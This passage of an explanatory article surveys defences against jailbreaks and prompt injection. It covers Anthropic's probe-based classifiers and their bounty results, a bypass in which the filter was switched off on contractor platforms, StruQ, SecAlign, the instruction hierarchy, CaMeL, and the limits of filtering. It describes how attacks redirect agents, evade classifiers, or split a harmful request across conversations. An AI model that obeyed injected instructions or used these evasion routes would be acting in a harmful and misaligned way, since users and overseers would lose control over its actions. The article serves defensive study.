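The final version uses a probe as the first stage. Like some prompt injection detectors, it reads the model's internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one model with publicly available weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

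Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange. An answer that ends with weapon instructions may begin with a harmless sentence, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score that sentence as harmful too. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word was less likely to raise an alarm.

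When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests, a probe and a classifier together did better than two classifiers, apparently because they shared fewer mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can influence a model's words more easily than its internal activity. That is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe alone with other classifiers on a fixed collection of old attacks. Attacks designed to beat a probe would test the claim better.

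Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### Counting serious flaws

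Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each version, this time with eight forbidden questions and rewards of up to $35,000. As before, an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five of the questions. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries the testers sent.

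| Version | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

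Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack got passing answers to all eight questions.

The counts are too small to show that the final version is more secure than the one before it. At the earlier version's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none almost half the time. There is better evidence for judging whole exchanges, because the three versions that do this had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the original design. The comparison is still rough, since Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

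The rate measures how often testers found a new way past the filter, not the chance that an attack will succeed. An attacker who has found one can keep using it until Anthropic fixes it.

A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers would find. No participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage version that had no probe. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

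Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but it measured the two rates under different rules and on different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

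Most of that traffic does not involve chemistry or biology, so 0.05% probably understates how often the filter affects scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

In later public tests, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that a well-resourced attacker could evade the classifiers on three Claude models with little loss in the models' abilities, while *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for the newer Claude Fable 5. The record supports the claim that the filter makes jailbreaks much harder to find, but not that it would stop a skilled team with time and money. If such a team published its method, beginners could use it too.

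The focus on beginners may also leave out scientists who pose a risk. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users Anthropic blocked included scientists. A scientist can check an answer and may need help with only one or two steps, so an attack that is far from universal could still be useful.

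### Traffic that skipped the filter

Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as well as a jailbreak. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap of this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside companies that vetted them had weak screening.

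A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped, because nothing on those platforms was going through it. Anthropic had planned to back up the live classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, but the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging that sent flagged conversations for review.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

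### The release pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing the development of AI, on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

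The essay also announced a separate measure, a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

"Misuse classifiers" can include filters against hacking as well as weapons, so the release pause isn't evidence that the weapons filters had failed. The pause is also compatible with the good test results from January, because if a filter misses the same share of attacks on a more capable model, the answers that get through can do more harm. The filter therefore has to improve as the models do.

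Outsiders will find it hard to judge when the classifiers are good enough. Anthropic has acknowledged that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed a framework for discussion.

A shop that finds a SQL injection vulnerability in its search page can parameterize the query and put the page back online the same day. Anthropic has no comparable fix for a model that can answer dangerous questions, so it is holding back new models while it works on the filter.

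## Separating instructions from data in systems built on language models

Prompt injection may be easier to fix than weapons questions, because the harmful instruction comes from someone with no right to give instructions. If the shop's email agent obeyed the staff and treated everything in a customer's email as data, it wouldn't need to recognize attacks. Prepared statements gave databases this separation between instructions and data. Researchers have tried to reproduce it by training the model not to follow instructions found in data, and by designing the surrounding software so that data can't determine the agent's actions.

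### Reserved markers

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to the telephone. Exchanges once sent control signals over the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. Phone companies eventually separated the two channels, and StruQ tries to do the same for a language model's instructions and data.

An application gives StruQ its instruction and its data separately. Ordinary code puts both into a template, marks the start of each part with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that would produce one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the pieces of another. This blocklist can be complete because StruQ's designers chose the markers themselves. But they also had to delete pairs of hash signs, after finding that the model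 sometimes treated them as a real marker.

Markers do little by themselves, because models normally follow instructions wherever they appear. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two small models on ordinary examples mixed with examples that had an extra instruction in the data. The correct answer was always the same as it would have been without the extra instruction.

The most effective handwritten attacks had succeeded 96% of the time, but now no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks that a computer refined for each task did better. The strongest, which used the model's internal calculations to search for effective text, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

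### Training a preference

*SecAlign* (2024) uses pairs of answers. One answers the real instruction, the other answers the injected one, and the model learns to prefer the first. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the answer to the real instruction is always the right one. Training tries to increase this margin:

margin = log(P(right) / P₀(right)) − log(P(wrong) / P₀(wrong))

P is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and P₀ is that probability before training. A larger margin makes the wrong answer less likely relative to the right one, but not impossible.

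SecAlign initially made agents much worse at completing tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks such as managing email and paying bills. The model's task completion rate fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples had nearly always put the injected instruction last, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's.

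The researchers fixed this by moving about half of the injected instructions to the beginning of the data and by using the model's own answers as training examples. The new version completed 84.5% of the tasks. It did better than the undefended model, but the researchers couldn't fully explain why, and the other models they trained this way didn't improve. Injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. But the kind of attack that had beaten StruQ still worked 47.1% of the time in a separate test, and the researchers say prompt injection isn't solved.

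### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's approach has more than two levels. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with the full powers of its kernel, and proposes that models follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order, from most to least privileged: the model provider's system message, the application developer, the user, and the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails.

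Guo and colleagues define the rule in terms of the set of answers that each level's instructions permit. The model should start with all possible answers and go down the levels, keeping only the answers that each level permits. If a level would leave no answers, the model should ignore that level's conflicting instructions.

This rule resolves conflicts, but many injections don't obviously conflict with anything. Read literally, it would let an agent follow an instruction in an email to forward sales figures unless someone with higher authority had forbidden it. StruQ's rule is stricter, because the model must never follow instructions in the data.

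To train GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues had another model write conflicting messages, try them out and revise them. A short program graded each response. The researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Across 16 tests, the average share of correct responses rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chats.

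### Why training can't guarantee the boundary

A prepared statement keeps data away from the SQL parser, but a language model has to read an email to answer it. The same network processes the email, the instructions, and any markers used to separate them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the research on rewording attacks that Willison described, measures how models use these markers. The researchers put the same ordinary web text inside the markers for different roles, such as user or tool, and trained probes to detect the role from the model's activations. When they applied the probes to text whose style didn't match its marker, style had more influence than the marker. This means an injection written like a user's message could lead the model to represent it internally as coming from the user. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes the researchers'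 conclusion that unless models learn to perceive roles properly, defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game."

Commercial models have become much harder to attack, but not in every setting. In the *Meta-SecAlign* tests, AgentDojo's injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a test of simpler instruction-following tasks, the success rates were 52.6% and 74.6%.

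Fixed tests can also be misleading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that adapted its attacks to twelve published defences, including detectors and trained models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time, and Meta-SecAlign failed 96% of the time.

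### CaMeL, step by step

The alternative is to assume that prompt injection can succeed and to limit what the model can do when it does. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models, only one of which processes untrusted text. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with one of their examples. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. The first model, called the privileged model, receives only this request. Before anyone opens the notes, it writes a plan as a short program, roughly like this:

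```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the second line, it gives the notes to another model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores the document's title and Bob's address without showing them to the privileged model.

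An instruction hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the plan. The program is like the SQL query with gaps, and the title and address are the values that fill them. If a program contains alternatives, such as sending one of two replies, untrusted text may influence which one runs but can't add another.

A value can still do harm. An attacker who can edit the notes might get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as written and send the document to the attacker, making the assistant a confused deputy. Willison's 2023 design had this flaw, and he credits DeepMind's researchers with finding it.

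CaMeL attaches a tag to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted, along with anything the program derives from it. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow the email if the user already trusts the address and otherwise require the user's approval. The policy can also check that the recipient is allowed to read the document, in case somebody has changed the title in the notes to that of a confidential file. No model takes part in the check, so persuasive text can't affect the result.

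CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No injection of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the agent without it. AgentDojo is an imperfect measure of usefulness because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found, some of its injections overwrite information the agent needs, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack.

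### When agents give each other work

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but many systems now have a coordinating agent that passes jobs to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. If the coordinator puts text from a database into its request to a second agent, it is again joining instructions and data in one string. The second agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model reads a stranger's text as part of that instruction.

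Their remedy resembles a prepared statement. Requests between agents keep the instruction and the values in separate fields, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model never reads the values.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the new protocol. They turned off CaMeL's policies for these tests, so the last result shows that attackers couldn't change the agents' plans, but attackers might still have been able to corrupt a value. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

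They measured the loss of usefulness on a separate set of professional tasks. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new protocol lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it. The researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns before the agents could do reasonably well.

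### Designs for agents with narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They ask instead what a more limited agent can do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

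| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | As a user, choose a different action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
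| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action the model takes before the removal |

The shop could use the first pattern for a chatbot on its website. The chatbot might give customers a link to their last order, send them to the page for changing a password, or send them to the page for changing a payment card. Customers can word a request in any way, but the model can only choose from this allowlist of three actions.

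The email agent is harder to restrict. With the second pattern, before opening the email, it could commit to looking up one order and replying to the sender, but then it couldn't help a customer who wanted something else.

### Passing numbers instead of text

An agent often has to decide what to do based on untrusted text. If a user asks it to buy a good hiking snack, for instance, it needs information from reviews. A strict separation between the two models would keep that information from the model that makes the decision.

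*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can pass on information only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can carry an instruction in the attacker's own words.

In the shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score across all the reviews. Jacob and his colleagues built two more agents in a similar way. One arranges meetings by email, and its quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of time slots. The other fixes software bugs, and its quarantined model converts a bug report into a category and the positions of suspicious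 lines of code.

| Agent | Tasks completed, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a score or a time slot contained most of what they needed. Bug reports explain problems in ordinary language, and much of that explanation doesn't fit into a category and some line numbers. The developer also has to design suitable types for every application, and the researchers needed considerable testing to do this for the bug-fixing agent. A dishonest reviewer can still push a score up or down, though the median limits the effect of any one review.

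### Letting an agent's powers drop

Another approach changes an agent's permissions according to what it reads. Narisetty and colleagues relate this to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In one version of Biba's model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. An agent that reads a stranger's message would likewise keep only the permissions the stranger has.

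Suppose O'Malley emails the shop. When the agent opens the email, the shop's software reduces the agent's permissions to O'Malley's own. The agent can still look up O'Malley's orders and answer a question about a late delivery. If the email contains an instruction to include another customer's address, the agent may be fooled into following it, but its request to the database fails, as it would if O'Malley tried it on the website.

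The rule depends on knowing who wrote each piece of text. O'Malley may forward someone else's message, and any instruction hidden in it would then run with O'Malley's permissions. An employee may paste a stranger's text into a request, and the software would treat it as the employee's own. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a deployed version of FIDES, another system that labels data by source, trusts text that a developer forgets to label. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of default.

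Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison described in 2025, is a simpler restriction. An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The shop's email agent has all three, so under Meta's rule it would need supervision, such as an employee approving each reply.

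### Use in products and the June 2026 evaluation

The instruction hierarchy has the clearest record of commercial use. OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini in 2024 and was still improving the training in 2026. Meta has released models trained with Meta-SecAlign under licences that allow commercial use.

Most of the published evidence for the designs outside the model comes from research prototypes. Developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, but two other systems, Progent and FORGE, can check an existing agent's actions without changes to its code. LaunchSafe, the company where Narisetty and colleagues work, is building security tools on the same principle.

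In a June 2026 evaluation, Narisetty and colleagues compared several of these designs but tested only Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. They ran a small open model on part of AgentDojo without a defence, with Progent, and with Progent against an attack they had written to get around it. Progent stopped most of the attacks, and the tailored attack did no better than the standard one. With Progent, the agent also completed noticeably fewer tasks. The researchers call the result preliminary because they tried only one kind of tailored attack, and its failure could mean either that the attack was weak or that the defence was strong. Their employer has a commercial interest in the approach.

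### Policies, approvals and misleading text

Somebody has to write the policies that these systems enforce. The shop's policies must set which addresses the agent may write to, which records each person may read and when the agent must ask for approval. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such rules. Progent uses a language model to write the policies, which saves work but gives attackers a model to try to fool. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on more open-ended tasks, and Narisetty and colleagues report that it found problems with assigning policies and with defences blocking legitimate work.

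Some requests require untrusted text to cause an action. For example, a user may ask an assistant to read an email and add any meeting proposed in it to the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such steps, but people who are asked too often start approving everything, a problem the CaMeL paper acknowledges.

They also found that private information could leak through the way a program runs. In one demonstration, an attacker causes an error and learns private information from its effect, much as attackers learned from whether Chrome's XSS Auditor had blocked a page.

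CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks whose only result is misleading text. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to summarize the day's emails, and one email gets the agent to report that a customer is owed a large refund. The agent has called no forbidden tool, and the summary has gone to the right person. A policy can prevent the agent from paying the refund, but the employee may pay it after reading the summary.

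## Where prompt filters repeat the earlier failures and where they differ

CaMeL and similar designs don't stop misleading text, and they make agents somewhat less useful, so developers will probably keep using filters as well. The older defences are a partial guide to how those filters will fail:

| | Databases, browsers and sandboxes | Prompt filters |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and interpreter read text differently | Often | Often, and no specification settles which reading is correct |
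| Attackers can vary the wording | Yes, within the interpreter's syntax | Yes, in any language or style |
| False positives limit strictness | Yes | Yes, though a threshold is easy to adjust |
| People rely on the filter too much | Yes, as with magic quotes | Probably, but the evidence is thinner |
| Filter catches attacks that nobody listed | Rarely | Often, but less than standard tests suggest |
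| Operator can learn from attacks | Usually through software updates | Quickly, if the provider runs the model |
| Structural alternative | Usually | Partial for prompt injection, very limited for harmful answers |

### Two readings of the same text

PostgreSQL's escaping functions and Internet Explorer's filter both failed because another program interpreted the same bytes differently. The same thing happened with Cortex, an AI agent made by the data company Snowflake. Cortex had a list of shell commands it could run without asking the user. In March 2026 Willison described a flaw that the security firm PromptArmor had found in it. A command could look like a harmless one on the list while the shell treated part of it as a second, hostile command. Snowflake has fixed the flaw, but Willison doesn't trust such lists at all. He would rather run an agent's commands in a sandbox and assume they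 can do anything.

A classifier can also interpret a prompt differently from the model it protects, often because the classifier is much smaller. The model may then be able to process a prompt that the classifier can't. A larger classifier would add cost and delay to every answer. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

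Chrome's developers reduced this kind of mismatch by putting the XSS Auditor behind the browser's own parser. Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's activations, is a similar improvement. But no specification defines what a model should understand from an email. HTML has one, so when two programs parse a page differently, someone can usually work out which is wrong and fix it.

### Beyond a list of phrases

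David C warns developers about any defence that resembles a deny-list, such as a filter for a well-known phrase that tells a model to ignore its instructions. An attacker can rephrase the instruction in infinitely many ways. MySpace's task of blocking scripts was easier in principle, because browsers had a large but finite set of features that could run one.

Measuring how much a classifier improves on such a list is harder than it seems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text to test classifiers trained on the activations of four language models. In the usual test, researchers mix the datasets and set aside part of the mixture. Fomin also ran a stricter test, in which each classifier was tested on a dataset it had seen no part of. Compared with the stricter test, the usual one overstated by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points how well the classifiers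 ranked attacks above harmless text.

One reason is that a classifier can learn to recognize where a text came from. If all the hostile training examples come from a hacking competition and all the harmless ones from a shop's inbox, the classifier can score well by recognizing competition entries. That won't help when the shop receives a hostile email that reads like its other mail. Fomin found that a program could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and that 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. Several standard remedies didn't close the gap.

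Fomin built these classifiers for the study, so commercial detectors may do better or worse. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), another study of detectors facing unfamiliar attacks, cites research in which several production detectors failed on instructions hidden in outside content. Classifiers recognize more than a blocklist would, but good results on familiar kinds of data don't show how much more.

Some companies also still block simple text patterns. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects Gemini in products such as Gmail. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tests, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variations and retrains its classifiers on them. Because retraining takes time, Google can respond to an urgent threat with a "point fix", such as a rule that blocks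 a particular text pattern. This job suits a blocklist better than the one MySpace gave it, because other defences remain in place and the classifier can later replace the rule.

### The cost of strictness

Stinner made pysandbox safer by removing features that ordinary programs needed. A developer who lowers a classifier's threshold similarly gives up some usefulness for safety, but can easily raise the threshold again.

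Training on attacks can also make a classifier flag prompts just for containing particular words. Researchers check for this with NotInject, which *Confidently Wrong* describes as a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in injections. A detector that flags them has the same fault as the filters that rejected Bogk's neighbour for living in Scunthorpe, even if its method is more complicated.

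### Trusting the filter

Magic quotes and AngularJS's sandbox encouraged programmers to rely on protection they didn't really have. There is less direct evidence that prompt filters have this effect, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a good place to look for it.

In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. The evidence it offered, as Willison describes it, included a test with 1,053 paid developers that replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused the command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models running in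 auto mode, and none succeeded.

Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. The XSS Auditor could do similar harm by disabling a script that protected a page. Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude hadn't followed an attacker's instructions. But a user who trusted auto mode would still have had malware on their computer.

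Rehberger's result is compatible with the 720 failed attempts because those attempts covered 72 prepared scenarios, and Rehberger was free to look for a weakness outside them.

Some actions may also bypass a classifier. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of Claude Code's permission system in which 36.8% of state-changing actions never went through the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files. The classifier missed 81% of the cases it should have blocked, though the evaluators deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous.

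Users weren't necessarily safer before auto mode, because its classifier replaced a check that hardly worked. Most of the developers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. The greater danger is that people will drop their other protections after a long period without a visible attack. Rehberger calls this the "normalization of deviance", sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when organizations ignore safety rules, get away with it and come to treat the risk as normal. Magic quotes gave programmers a similar false sense of security.

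### A confusable deputy

David C considers it "dangerous" to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because people who know SQL injection may expect the same kind of fix. On this view, people who mark data or train models to prioritize instructions are trying to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks.

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. Hardy could fix the compiler's confusion by having customers supply capabilities, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and use ordinary software to limit it. Marking outside text as data can still make attacks harder. David C tells buyers to avoid products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and tells organizations that can't tolerate the remaining risk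 to consider whether a language model is suitable for the job.

The article also warns that companies could repeat the history of SQL injection, which caused about a decade of breaches before better defaults became common. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, which is hard to reconcile with its second place in MITRE's 2025 ranking. If programmers still make this mistake when a complete fix is available, there is even more reason to worry about prompt injection, which has no complete fix.

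Tallam calls the SQL comparison "partially correct but materially incomplete" for another reason: agents can expose information even if nobody deceives them. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads sales records, another reads staff schedules and a third combines them in a report. Each of the first two may have permission to read its own data, but the report could reveal how much each employee sold, which the person who requested it may have no right to know. Tallam argues that no single technique prevents such leaks the way parameterization prevents SQL injection.

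*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) finds that earlier surveys of web security generally assume predictable processing and clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. A language model that reads strangers' emails has neither, so standard web security advice may need more adapting than its familiar terms suggest.

### Watching for attacks

A company that runs its own model has an advantage over the developers of browser filters and sandboxes because it can observe attacks as they happen and update its classifier for every customer at once. vm2's maintainers had to publish a new version and rely on users to install it.

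David C recommends keeping detailed logs because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and failed attempts to use a tool may reveal the early tries. OpenAI hopes that finding and countering attacks quickly will substantially reduce the risk over time, although The Decoder reports that the company expects the work to take years.

Watching accounts is more useful against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. If a person tries to jailbreak Claude, Anthropic can investigate and close their account. If somebody sends a hostile email to the shop's agent, the agent's account belongs to the shop. The provider may learn from the email and retrain its detector, but the attacker may not have an account to close.

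Even with jailbreaks, a provider may see only part of what a user is doing. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* that someone can divide a harmful project into acceptable questions and spread them across separate conversations, accounts or companies. This works only for someone who knows how the parts fit together, so it is less useful to the beginners Anthropic worries about most.

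### What the impossibility results assume

Several mathematical results show that no filter can be perfect, but they rule out less than their titles may suggest.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), the first version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues argued that developers should treat filtering as a security problem rather than one that better machine learning will eventually solve. One of their arguments concerns a filter that must decide whether code written by a model is malware. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program. The same is true of any question about what a program computes, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

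Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealized machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also guarantees only that difficult cases exist, and attackers may not be able to find or use them.

Their second result applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any code the user describes, and that the filter sees only the encoded answer. For any harmless text, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one. The filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind, so it can't safely approve anything. If Σₙ is the set of all texts up to n tokens long and P is the set that the filter permits, there are only two possibilities:

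P = ∅ or P = Σₙ

The filter must therefore block everything or allow everything, unless it also sees the question, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues also left out filters that read a model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows more generally that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can enforce a rule perfectly only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some procedure correctly classifies every answer as permitted or forbidden. If the rule is undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden answer must also block infinitely many permitted ones, however good its training data.

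The shop could exactly enforce a rule that its agent's replies contain no links except those on an approved list, but it couldn't expect to exactly enforce a rule against any code that would behave maliciously. When a rule is undecidable, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends writing it on the assumption that whatever enforces it will make mistakes. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) also uses mathematical logic, specifically Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to derive limits on AI safeguards.

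Ball and colleagues consider computing power instead. Their main theorem covers prompt filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. The theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which take a chosen amount of time to solve even with many computers working in parallel. Under that assumption, for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones, because the filter lacks the time to uncover a meaning that the model can.

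The researchers built a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may seem contrived. One such model is enough to show that no single filter can work for every model, which matters to a regulator who wants to check models without seeing inside them. The proof doesn't show that every filter for Claude or GPT-6 has this weakness.

They also prove a limit on filters that check answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. The proof assumes harm that takes far more computation to judge than the filter can perform. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that if harm is easy to recognize, a filter for it is easy to build. A third theorem extends the limits to filters that rewrite prompts, but it depends on watermarks that survive the rewriting.

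The first version of this paper had a broader title, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), and argued that developers can't rely on an external filter to supply a model's judgment. The theorems support this claim best when the filter is much weaker than the model.

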